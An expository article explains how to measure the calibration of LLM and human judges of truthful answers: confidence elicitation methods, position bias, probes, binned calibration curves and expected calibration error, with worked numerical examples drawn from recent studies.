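# Calibration of LLM and Human Judges of Truthful Answers

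## Judges, confidence and what it means to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence in its verdicts matches how often those verdicts are right. In the evaluation of AI systems, a judge is a model or a person that scores an answer or chooses between answers. Its verdict on each item is a label, a score or a choice, and many judges also attach a probability to each verdict. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure that the first of two answers is the truthful one, it is right about four times in five. Statisticians have tested forecasters this way for decades, and one of the standard error measures comes from a 1950 article in a meteorological journal.

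### Why models judge other models

Many judges are now large language models (LLMs). A program can check a short factual answer against a key, but an essay, a summary or a piece of advice has no key, so a judge has to read it. Human judging takes time and money, and *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason LLM judges have spread. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, to supply a reward signal during training, and to pick the best of several answers.

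Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. Fewer than 1% of these used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked the LLM judge against people. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) notes that when researchers do run a check, it is typically a correlation with a reference measure they chose themselves. Such a correlation doesn't test the judge's confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats confidence as a separate measurement problem, which is reasonable because a judge could agree with people 90% of the time and still be just as confident when it disagrees.

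### Pairwise and pointwise judgement

In pairwise judgement, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie. In pointwise judgement, it assesses a single answer on its own. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses typical prompts. Under the pointwise prompt, the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 that takes in helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Under the pairwise prompt, it answers A, B or tie and gives a confidence rating. A pointwise verdict can also be a yes or no. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 if it deems the answer correct and 0 if not.

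Pairwise comparison is the usual way to collect preferences, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that marking a student's solution calls for an absolute grade. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features of style sway pairwise verdicts much more easily than absolute grades.

A pairwise verdict only compares two answers, so a judge can be confident and correct in picking the better of two false ones. A pointwise score rates the quality of an answer, not the judge's confidence in that rating. A judge that gives 90 out of 100 might be very sure or quite unsure that 90 is the right mark. The rating and the confidence are easier to confuse when the verdict is yes or no. A judge that puts the chance of an answer being correct at 10% should return "no", and its confidence in that verdict is 90%.

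### What a verdict can be right about

Whether a verdict counts as right depends on what one checks it against, which may be the truth, the content of a source text, or people's preferences.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct about the world. Testing judges on truth requires questions with known answers. JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues' test set, contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one subtly wrong, so style gives the judge little help. In 2024 many strong models did only slightly better than guessing. That result is now out of date. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores of 93.5 and 80.5 for the model Kimi K3 under the two conditions it compares, apparently on the knowledge questions alone.

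An answer is *faithful* if a supplied source text supports it, whether or not that text is correct. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies a strict test that passes a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful and false. If the article had misprinted the year as 2016, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, while one that silently corrected the year to 2019 would be true but unfaithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that outside knowledge supports but the document does not.

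People's *preferences* are a third standard, and they can differ from the other two. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should ask first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but does not attempt the question. "Madrid" is better than both, even if plainly worded. Crowd workers do not reliably follow this order on difficult questions, and may prefer a longer or more plausible answer to a correct one. Human ratings are not a fixed standard either. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at one widely used set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators had compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale, while later studies asked LLM judges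 for scores on scales from three points to a hundred and then compared the results.

The choice of standard can change how well calibrated a judge appears, so a claim that a judge is calibrated is incomplete without the standard used. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked the same judges for their confidence on pairs with correctness labels and on pairs with human-preference labels. For a judge built on Qwen 32B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points on correctness and 19 on preference. For one built on Llama 70B, the gap was 13 points on correctness and 12 on preference. The questions also differed between the two sets, so the Qwen result can't be attributed to the labels alone.

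### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A judge is *calibrated* if, among the verdicts to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are right:

P(verdict is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p that the judge uses.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole population of verdicts, not of any single verdict. It is distinct from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right.

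Calibration is also distinct from *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Take three imaginary judges, each of which delivers 200 pairwise verdicts and gets 120 of them right.

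| Confidence reported | Verdicts that were right | Accuracy | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all 200 | 120 of 200 | 60% | yes | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50, 50% on 150 | 45 of 50, 75 of 150 | 60% | yes | 0.66 |
| 99% on 50, 80% on 150 | 45 of 50, 75 of 150 | 60% | no | 0.66 |

The judge that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate its good verdicts from its bad ones. Someone with time to recheck 150 verdicts would not know which to choose. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The judge that reports 90% or 50% has the same accuracy and is far more useful, since a user can accept the 50 confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. The judge that reports 99% or 80% sorts its verdicts just as well, so its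 AUROC is the same. But a user who accepts anything at 80% or above would accept 150 verdicts that are right only half the time.

A well-calibrated model can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors if its confidence only moderately separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider in line with published results on factual questions. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the less confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. They simulated a model answering questions, but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge that withholds verdicts.

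The word "calibration" has different meanings in this literature. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) explicitly uses it to mean ranking, or discrimination. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses it to mean adjusting several judges' scores so that they share a common scale. A judge could be well calibrated in either of these senses and still be right only half the time when it reports 80% confidence.

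### Two meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to the judge or to the answer being judged. *Judge confidence* is the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict being right. *Expressed confidence* is how sure the answer's wording sounds.

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia. One writes "It is certainly Sydney" and the other writes "I think it may be Canberra". The false answer expresses high confidence and the true one expresses low confidence. A competent judge would mark the first wrong and the second right, perhaps with 97% confidence both times. The confidence an answer expresses is defined separately from the judge's confidence in its verdict. Whether assertive wording still makes judges favor an answer is an empirical question, which Tripathi and colleagues could study because one can make an answer more assertive without improving it.

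The confidence expressed in an answer may not reflect how certain the model that wrote it is. Yona and colleagues distinguish a model's linguistic uncertainty, the hedging in its text, from its intrinsic uncertainty, which shows in whether it would give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model can state an answer without hedging even when it would contradict that answer on the next attempt.

A sentence such as "the truthful answer wins more often as confidence rises" can mean two things. It may mean that the judge is right more often when it reports a higher probability, which is about the judge's calibration. Or it may mean that answers written in a more confident tone are more often true, which would be a finding about the models that write the answers, not about the judge's calibration.

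### Slope and diagonal

Even on that first reading, "the judge prefers the truth as its confidence rises" is a weaker claim than saying the judge is calibrated. Suppose we group verdicts of similar confidence into bins and plot the share of right verdicts in each bin against the judge's confidence. The claim is true if the curve rises from left to right, but the judge is calibrated only if the curve lies on the diagonal, where the share of right verdicts equals the stated confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

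Let a(c) be the share of verdicts given at confidence c that are right. The slope claim is that a(c) increases with c, while calibration means that a(c) = c, so that the curve lies on the diagonal. A calibrated judge's curve must therefore rise, provided the judge uses more than one level of confidence. The judge that always reports 60% has only a single point on the graph, which lies on the diagonal but has no slope. A rising curve can also be far from the diagonal, as the judge that reports 99% or 80% shows. A rising curve is enough for deciding which verdicts to recheck first. Reading "80%" as a probability, or setting a threshold that guarantees some error rate, requires calibration or a correction that restores it.

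A real case comes from Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, who had 14 models judge the JudgeBench pairs and state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each choice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, was right on 63% of the 350 pairs. Their percentages for different confidence bands allow a rough reconstruction of its curve:

| GPT-4.1's stated confidence | Verdicts | Right |
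|---|---|---|
| top 10 points of the scale | 133 | 111 (83%) |
| next 5 points | 127 | 69 (54%) |
| everything lower | 90 | 41 (46%) |

The curve rises, steeply near the top, but runs far below the diagonal. Verdicts with a stated confidence of 85 to 90 were right little more than half the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26 percentage points. The published bands also include any verdicts at the very bottom of the scale, which should be rare when a judge is choosing the better of two answers.

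Other judges are no more accurate when they are more confident. Mistral-Nemo, a weaker open model in the same comparison, placed 89% of its verdicts in the top confidence band and was right on 20% of those, the same as its overall rate. (Accuracy on JudgeBench's two-way choices can fall below 50% because the usual procedure asks twice, with the answers swapped, and counts contradictory verdicts as an error.) *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models judging their own answers on four datasets. Across 17,420 verdicts, mean confidence was 0.005 higher when the model was right than when it was wrong. The difference was negative in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, which means that a straight line fitted to confidence and correctness slopes downward. The size of the difference is harder to interpret than its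 sign, because a judge whose confidences all fall within a narrow range will show a small difference however well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

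## How a confidence figure is obtained from a judge

GPT-4.1's curve on the JudgeBench pairs comes from percentages that the model wrote next to its verdicts. A confidence figure can also come from running the judge several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict, reading the probability it assigns to the letter it outputs, or training a small predictor on its internal activations. These methods can give very different figures for the same verdict, so a calibration curve describes the judge and the method together.

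### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the judge how confident it is. Tian and colleagues asked for the verdict first, then a confidence score, then an explanation. Radharapu and colleagues had the judge reason first, then give its verdict, then state how likely the verdict was to be correct. Stating the figure takes only a few extra tokens (words or pieces of words), and the method works with closed models whose internal probabilities a user can't see. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges gave better-calibrated figures when prompted to express any uncertainty in their reasoning.

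In practice, models use very little of the scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on answering questions, not judging, and found that they used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42% of cases, and its three most common values covered 85% of cases. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had models label text, which is closer to a judge's choice from fixed verdicts. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B used eight values and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Shortening the scale to 0 to 9 didn't help, because although seven values appeared, most responses were 8 or 9.

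Clustered figures can still rank answers roughly, and *Rescaling confidence* reports that AUROC stayed fairly high. But verdicts that all have a confidence of 95% can't be ranked against each other. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose averaging the digits a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. On a scale of 0 to 9, a model that puts probability 0.7 on "9" and 0.3 on "8" would get 8.7 instead of 9. This needs access to the token probabilities but no extra run. It raised their measure of how well confidence selects accurate labels by 2.3 points.

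It is also unclear what a stated percentage measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and could either commit, so that a fictitious user would receive the answer, or abstain and reply "I don't know". For four models that do not reason before answering, numerical ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68 for separating right from wrong answers, and typically 0.20 higher for the decision. If the rating were simply an estimate of correctness, one might expect the two AUROCs to be about equal. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did.

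A model that commits whenever its confidence passes some threshold would produce the same pattern, even if its confidence were a noisy but genuine estimate of correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed from the ratings whatever they shared with the token probabilities. What remained still predicted commitment, but predicted correctness at close to chance. This rules out that explanation only to the extent that token probabilities capture what the model knows about whether its answer is right. The models were also answering questions, not judging answers. If the result carries over to judges, a judge's 95% confidence would mainly indicate that it would stand by its verdict.

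Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, came closer to testing judging by inserting a ready-made answer and having the model write only the probability that it was correct. On average, five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The wrong answer got the higher figure in 22% of pairs, and the figures were equal in 46%. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, replacing the first listed form with the dataset's reference form raised confidence by 0.114, though both were correct. Larger models may well do better.

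### Running the judge several times

An unsure judge may choose differently when asked again. At a sampling temperature above zero, a model picks each token partly at random, so identical prompts can produce different verdicts. In repeated sampling, the judge gives only a verdict in each of several runs. The majority verdict becomes the final one, and the share of runs that agree with it is the confidence. If eight of ten runs choose the first answer, the confidence is 0.8. A variant changes the prompt between runs, for example by having the judge simulate different annotators. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself under fixed settings "self-reliability", and notes that studies often fail to report it for both LLM and human judges.

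Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and settled on ten runs at 0.7. More runs helped little and tended to make judges more overconfident. With ten runs and two possible verdicts, the majority share can take only six values, from 0.5 to 1.0, so the resulting confidence figures are coarse.

The extra runs don't reliably improve calibration. Tian and colleagues also used ten runs at a temperature of 0.7, and for nine of their 14 judges the average gap between confidence and accuracy was wider than with stated percentages. For Claude Sonnet 4 the gap grew from 18 to 35 percentage points, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it shrank from 30 to 14.

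Repeated sampling detects errors that vary from run to run, but it can't detect errors that the model makes every time, which can be common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of GPQA entries, where an entry is one participant's 50 answers to one question. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those entries. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%).

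GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who ran them, so drawing more samples would not have corrected these errors. Some of the agreement also depended on the positions of the options. When Ding reordered the options of 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across the orderings for only 56% of them.

Ding's models answered questions rather than judging answers, and some of the GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong key. GPT-4.1 is also an older model. In a small check with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact rates may not transfer to judges, but the mechanism probably does, because a judge with a fixed misconception about the subject will repeat the same verdict. *Consensus is Not Verification*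 (2026) similarly concludes that when nothing can check sampled answers, extra samples mostly reinforce shared errors.

Agreement is more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms used 60% fewer samples at the same error rate.

### Reading the token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B", the logits l_A and l_B of those two letters give a probability:

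p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

The verdict is the letter with the higher probability, and the confidence is max(p(A), 1 − p(A)). Since p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(l_A − l_B)), where l_A and l_B are the logits of the two letters, the confidence depends only on the difference between them. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1.5 gives 82%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The same function can convert the difference between two scores from a preference model (a model trained on human choices) into a probability.

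This method takes a single run and gives a continuous figure, so it avoids the clustering of stated percentages. However, it requires access to the probabilities, which many providers do not offer, and the figures can cluster near 100%. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1's verdicts under this method were again right 63% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points, so its average confidence was probably close to 98%. Tian and colleagues tabulate results under this method for eight judges, and six of them had a wider gap than with stated percentages.

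It is harder to get a confidence figure from a judge that writes out its reasoning. Such a judge has usually named the winner before it gives its verdict, so the final letter may be almost certain however weak the reasoning was. Radharapu and colleagues tested a more general score, the maximum token probability, on seven of these judges. For five of them, its AUROC on JudgeBench was between 0.43 and 0.52, which is about chance.

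Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers that models had already given to short questions and measured the probability of each answer, changing only the text before it. The answer, its stated confidence and its correctness stayed fixed. For answers of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

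The change in context affected both the ranking of answers and the level of the figures. Average AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. A study's choice of context would therefore tend to determine which method appeared to rank answers better. The method with the smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy also changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction.

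These were again models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answering questions. Picking a lettered option is closer to a pairwise verdict than writing an answer is. When the models picked a letter, AUROC moved by only 0.04 on average and the better-ranking method never changed, but one of the five models still showed large shifts in calibration. So the effect may be smaller for judges that return one letter, but I would not assume it vanishes.

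*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that common methods of estimating confidence, even those with good calibration or discrimination, could give different figures when the prompt was reworded, or nearly the same figure when the meaning of the answer changed. A confidence figure is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang also found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

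### Position bias and order averaging

A pairwise judge has to see one answer first, and some judges favour an answer because of its place. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.9 to whichever answer comes first. With answer A first, p(A) is 0.9. With the order reversed, B gets 0.9 and p(A) falls to 0.1. The average over both orders is 0.5, so the judge's confidence concerned the position and not the answers. Here is that judge beside two other imaginary ones:

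| Judge | p(A) with A first | p(A) with A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows position | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mostly follows content | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Cannot decide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One judge in *OSCAR* (2026) saw the same pairs of responses in both orders and chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements. Repeated sampling in a single order would miss this bias, because a judge that always chooses the first response would pick the same one in every run.

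*SCOPE* (2026) measures confidence by scoring each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities for the same answer. It treats an average near 0.5 as high uncertainty. The same correction works when the judge states its confidence as a percentage. If the judge picks A with 90% confidence in one order and B with 90% in the other, the two values of p(A) are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. This method requires running the judge twice on every pair.

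Averaging over the two orders loses some information, because a judge that follows position and a judge that cannot decide both get 0.5, although only the first reversed its verdict. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses pairwise judges to compare research ideas, therefore reports order-dependent pairs separately. It also counts each pair once, since treating the two orders as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

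Averaging can also leave a judge's confidence too close to 0.5. For example, a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first might add 2.2 to the logit difference, which is enough to turn a tie into 0.9. If answer A is better by 1 on the same scale, p(A) would be 0.73 without the position effect. With it, p(A) is 0.96 when A comes first and 0.23 when A comes second, and the average is 0.60.

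*OSCAR* measured this loss in real judges by estimating how strongly their preferences respond to differences between the models that wrote the answers. For Llama 4 Scout, the estimate after order averaging was only 54% of the estimate with position modelled separately. For a small Gemma model, it was 71%. *OSCAR* therefore estimates a position effect for each judge, along with effects for answer length and for answers from the judge's own model family.

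### Training a linear probe on the hidden states

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to predict something. Radharapu and colleagues fitted one to predict whether a judge's verdict was right, without changing the judge. They took the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer, h, computed ŷ = w·h + b, and clipped the result to between 0 and 1.

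They chose w and b to minimise the Brier score, the mean of (ŷ − y)², where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This loss rewards honest probabilities. If verdicts of a certain kind are right with probability p, the expected loss from reporting ŷ for them is

p(1 − ŷ)² + (1 − p)ŷ² = (ŷ − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when ŷ = p. Training used 4,000 labelled pairs, half with correctness labels and half with human preferences, all from a collection called PPE. The probe was then tested on other PPE pairs and on two test sets that had played no part in the training, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

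The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Each figure is a mean over six judges: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and a version of each that its developers had fine-tuned for judging.

| Test set | Stated percentage | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 13.4 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| PPE, preference | 16.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| JudgeBench | 16.2 | 19.0 | 8.5 |
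| RewardBench | 4.0 | 8.2 | 12.9 |

The probe did best on the first three sets. It needed one run of the judge, while repeated sampling needed ten, so it used roughly a tenth of the compute. Getting a stated percentage also takes one run, so the probe saves no compute over that method.

On RewardBench the probe did worst, because its estimates were too low. RewardBench is easier than JudgeBench, with the study's judges averaging 86% accuracy against 67%. A judge that states about 95% on nearly everything will look well calibrated on a set where it is right 94% of the time, as Qwen 32B was. Caution is desirable where accepting a wrong verdict has serious consequences, as Radharapu and colleagues argue, but underconfidence also sends many correct verdicts to needless review. The caution depends partly on the training loss. When they trained the Llama 70B probe with cross-entropy, another standard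 loss, its gap on RewardBench fell from 12 points to 7, but its gap on JudgeBench rose from 6 to 22.

The probe improved calibration far more than discrimination. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was within two points of the stated percentage's for five of seven judges, and it was lower for GPT-OSS 20B. For Qwen 32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 and the stated percentage's was 0.69. The probe also had an advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts while the stated percentages were not corrected. Using the same labels to correct the percentages might therefore achieve some of the gain without a probe.

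A probe requires enough verdicts with known outcomes to train on and access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most closed models. Fine-tuning the judge can change the information in those states, so the probe may need retraining.

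## How the binned curve is built and read

Testing calibration requires groups of verdicts, whichever method supplies the confidence. Continuous confidence scores are rarely identical, so researchers usually group similar ones into bins, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains.

### From pairs of answers to a curve

For a pairwise judge that should favour the truth, the procedure has six steps.

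1. For each question, pair a truthful answer with a false one. The two should be alike in length and style, so that the judge can't find the truthful one by its looks.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which answer the judge sees first.
3. Record the order, the verdict and the judge's confidence in its choice.
4. Sort the verdicts from least to most confident.
5. Cut the sorted list into ten groups of equal size, the decile bins.
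6. For each bin, plot the mean confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of verdicts that chose the truthful answer. Add the diagonal for comparison.

The procedure needs only small changes for yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether an answer contained a given type of error and took the larger of the two label probabilities as the confidence. When the two were equal, they kept the label the model had returned. A pairwise study needs a similar rule for a probability of exactly 0.5, and researchers must choose it before anyone looks at the answer key.

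The coin toss matters because many judges favour the answer in a particular position. If the truthful answer always came first, a judge that always chose the first answer with 95% confidence would be right every time. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two texts in both orders. Depending on the model, reversing the order changed which text was chosen in roughly 24% to 45% of pairs. On about three quarters of those pairs, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times. Random order doesn't remove this bias, but it makes the bias count as error.

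### Which probability may set the bins

Binning the pairs by the probability that the judge gave to the truthful answer, and then plotting how often it chose that answer, is circular. The judge chooses the truthful answer exactly when it gives that answer more than 0.5, so the share of pairs where it does so is 0 in every bin below 0.5 and 1 in every bin above it.

Suppose a judge is right on 670 of 1,000 pairs. Sorting this way puts the 330 errors first, so the share of correct judgments is 0 in the three lowest deciles, 0.70 in the fourth and 1 in the other six. Any judge with 67% accuracy gets the same ten shares, even if it picked its confidence figures at random.

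The mistake is that a verdict's horizontal position depends on the answer key. A verdict with 80% confidence goes to 0.8 if it is right and to 0.2 if it is wrong, so the sorting has already separated right verdicts from wrong ones. A closely related problem arises in forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) advises against grouping forecasts by what later happened, but finds no such difficulty in grouping them by the forecast. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a grocery item that sells 1,234 times in a day. Good forecasts for such days should average less than 1,234, because days chosen for their high sales include many on which demand happened to be unusually strong. An evaluator who requires an average of 1,234 therefore rewards forecasts that are too high.

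There are two valid ways to set the bins:

- **By the probability that the first answer is better.** The vertical axis is the share of pairs in which the first answer is the truthful one. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.
- **By confidence in the chosen answer.** The vertical axis is the share of verdicts that are right. The horizontal axis runs from 0.5 to 1, since a judge that gave its choice less than 0.5 would have chosen the other answer.

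*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) used the second form to test predictions of people's preferences. It always predicted the more likely of two orderings, grouped the predictions by probability in steps of 0.05 from 0.50 to 1.00, and counted the correct ones in each group.

For a preference model that scores each answer separately, the two forms carry the same information. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that each pair is equivalent to its flipped copy with the label reversed, which makes the curve from 0 to 1 symmetric about (0.5, 0.5). An LLM judge that reads both answers together may not have this symmetry. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence in its pick on each of 1,000 pairs, with the answers in random order. It picks the first answer 600 times and is right 450 times (75%). It picks the second answer 400 times and is right 350 times (87.5%). Overall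 it is right on 800 pairs, so the second form shows perfect calibration. The first form shows overconfidence when the judge picks the first answer and underconfidence when it picks the second.

The first form also depends on the coin toss. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores every pair with the preferred item second, so the correct label is always 1 and its diagrams cover only half of the probability range. The fixed order should matter little for a model that scores items separately. If an LLM judge's pairs were stored this way, the probability that the second answer is better would always be the probability given to the truthful answer, and the plot would be circular again.

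### A worked example

In this invented example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers in random order. The verdicts are then sorted by confidence in the chosen answer and split into deciles of 100.

| Decile | Mean confidence | Share truthful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .50 | .02 |
| 2 | .57 | .54 | .03 |
| 3 | .63 | .58 | .05 |
| 4 | .69 | .62 | .07 |
| 5 | .75 | .66 | .09 |
| 6 | .81 | .70 | .11 |
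| 7 | .87 | .74 | .13 |
| 8 | .92 | .77 | .15 |
| 9 | .96 | .79 | .17 |
| 10 | .99 | .80 | .19 |

The curve rises throughout, so this judge chooses the truthful answer more often when its confidence is higher, but it isn't calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error (ECE), is .101, and the gap widens steadily toward the top. In the top decile, the judge's confidence is 99% and its accuracy is 80%. Someone who accepted every verdict in the top three deciles would be right on 236 of 300, or 79%, while the judge's mean confidence there is 96%.

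The judge's mean confidence over all 1,000 verdicts is .771 and its accuracy is .670. The difference, .101, equals the ECE because the gaps in all the bins have the same sign. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that calibration error can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and that it is larger only if the judge is overconfident in some places and underconfident in others. Here the ECE therefore gives no more information than the two averages, and only the curve shows that the judge is worst calibrated at the highest confidence levels.

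### Deciles and equal-width bins

Deciles hold equal numbers of verdicts. The common alternative is to divide the scale into intervals of equal width, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, which can hold different numbers of verdicts. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the first scheme uniform-mass binning and the second uniform-width binning.

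Ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1 leave only five in use when confidence starts at 0.5. If every verdict in the example had its decile's mean confidence, those five would look like this:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Share truthful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 to .6 | 200 | .545 | .520 | .025 |
| .6 to .7 | 200 | .660 | .600 | .060 |
| .7 to .8 | 100 | .750 | .660 | .090 |
| .8 to .9 | 200 | .840 | .720 | .120 |
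| .9 to 1 | 300 | .957 | .787 | .170 |

The ECE is still .101 because all the gaps have the same sign, but the 300 most confident verdicts are now merged into one point, so the curve no longer shows the gap of .19. Equal-width bins have the advantage of covering the same range of confidence for every judge, such as .9 to 1, while the top decile might begin at .97 for one judge and .80 for another.

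Some equal-width bins may be nearly empty, which makes their averages unreliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) switched to bins with equal numbers of items because a strong model rarely reports confidence below 0.25 on a four-option question. It sets the number of bins to log₂ N + 1, rounded up, where N is the number of items, with a minimum of five bins. For 1,000 items this gives 11 bins, close to the ten of the decile method.

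The effect of the choice of binning rule varies by dataset. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of one decision model, a model that returns a probability for each label in a fixed set, under five binning rules. The ECE ranged from .133 with five equal-width bins to .156 with twenty, and was .141 with ten equal-sized bins. Under every rule, the original probabilities had a higher ECE than two corrected versions, and the two corrected versions ranked in the same order. A ranking made with one rule can therefore stay the same under other rules even though the ECE values change, but comparing ECEs from two studies that used different rules is much riskier.

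### When many verdicts share one value

The method of deciles assumes that sorting puts the verdicts in a meaningful order. Judges that state a percentage often violate this assumption by giving many verdicts the same number. Dai and Wang (2026, *Beyond 0–100*, also titled *Rescaling confidence*) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. If a judge did the same on 1,000 pairs, about 680 verdicts would tie for the highest confidence. The top six deciles would all sit at 100% on the horizontal axis, and the "most confident tenth" would be an arbitrary 100 of the 680.

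How software breaks ties can then change the result. Suppose 400 verdicts have a confidence of .95 and 340 of them are right. The gap is .95 − .85 = .10. If the data file lists the 60 errors first, cutting the 400 into four equal bins gives shares correct of .40, 1, 1 and 1. The gaps are then .55, .05, .05 and .05, with an average of .175. Shuffling the file first avoids this extreme but still produces four points that differ only by chance.

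It is better to keep tied verdicts in the same bin, even if the bins end up unequal in size, and to weight each bin by its number of verdicts. When a judge uses only a few values, each value can have its own point, and bins are unnecessary.

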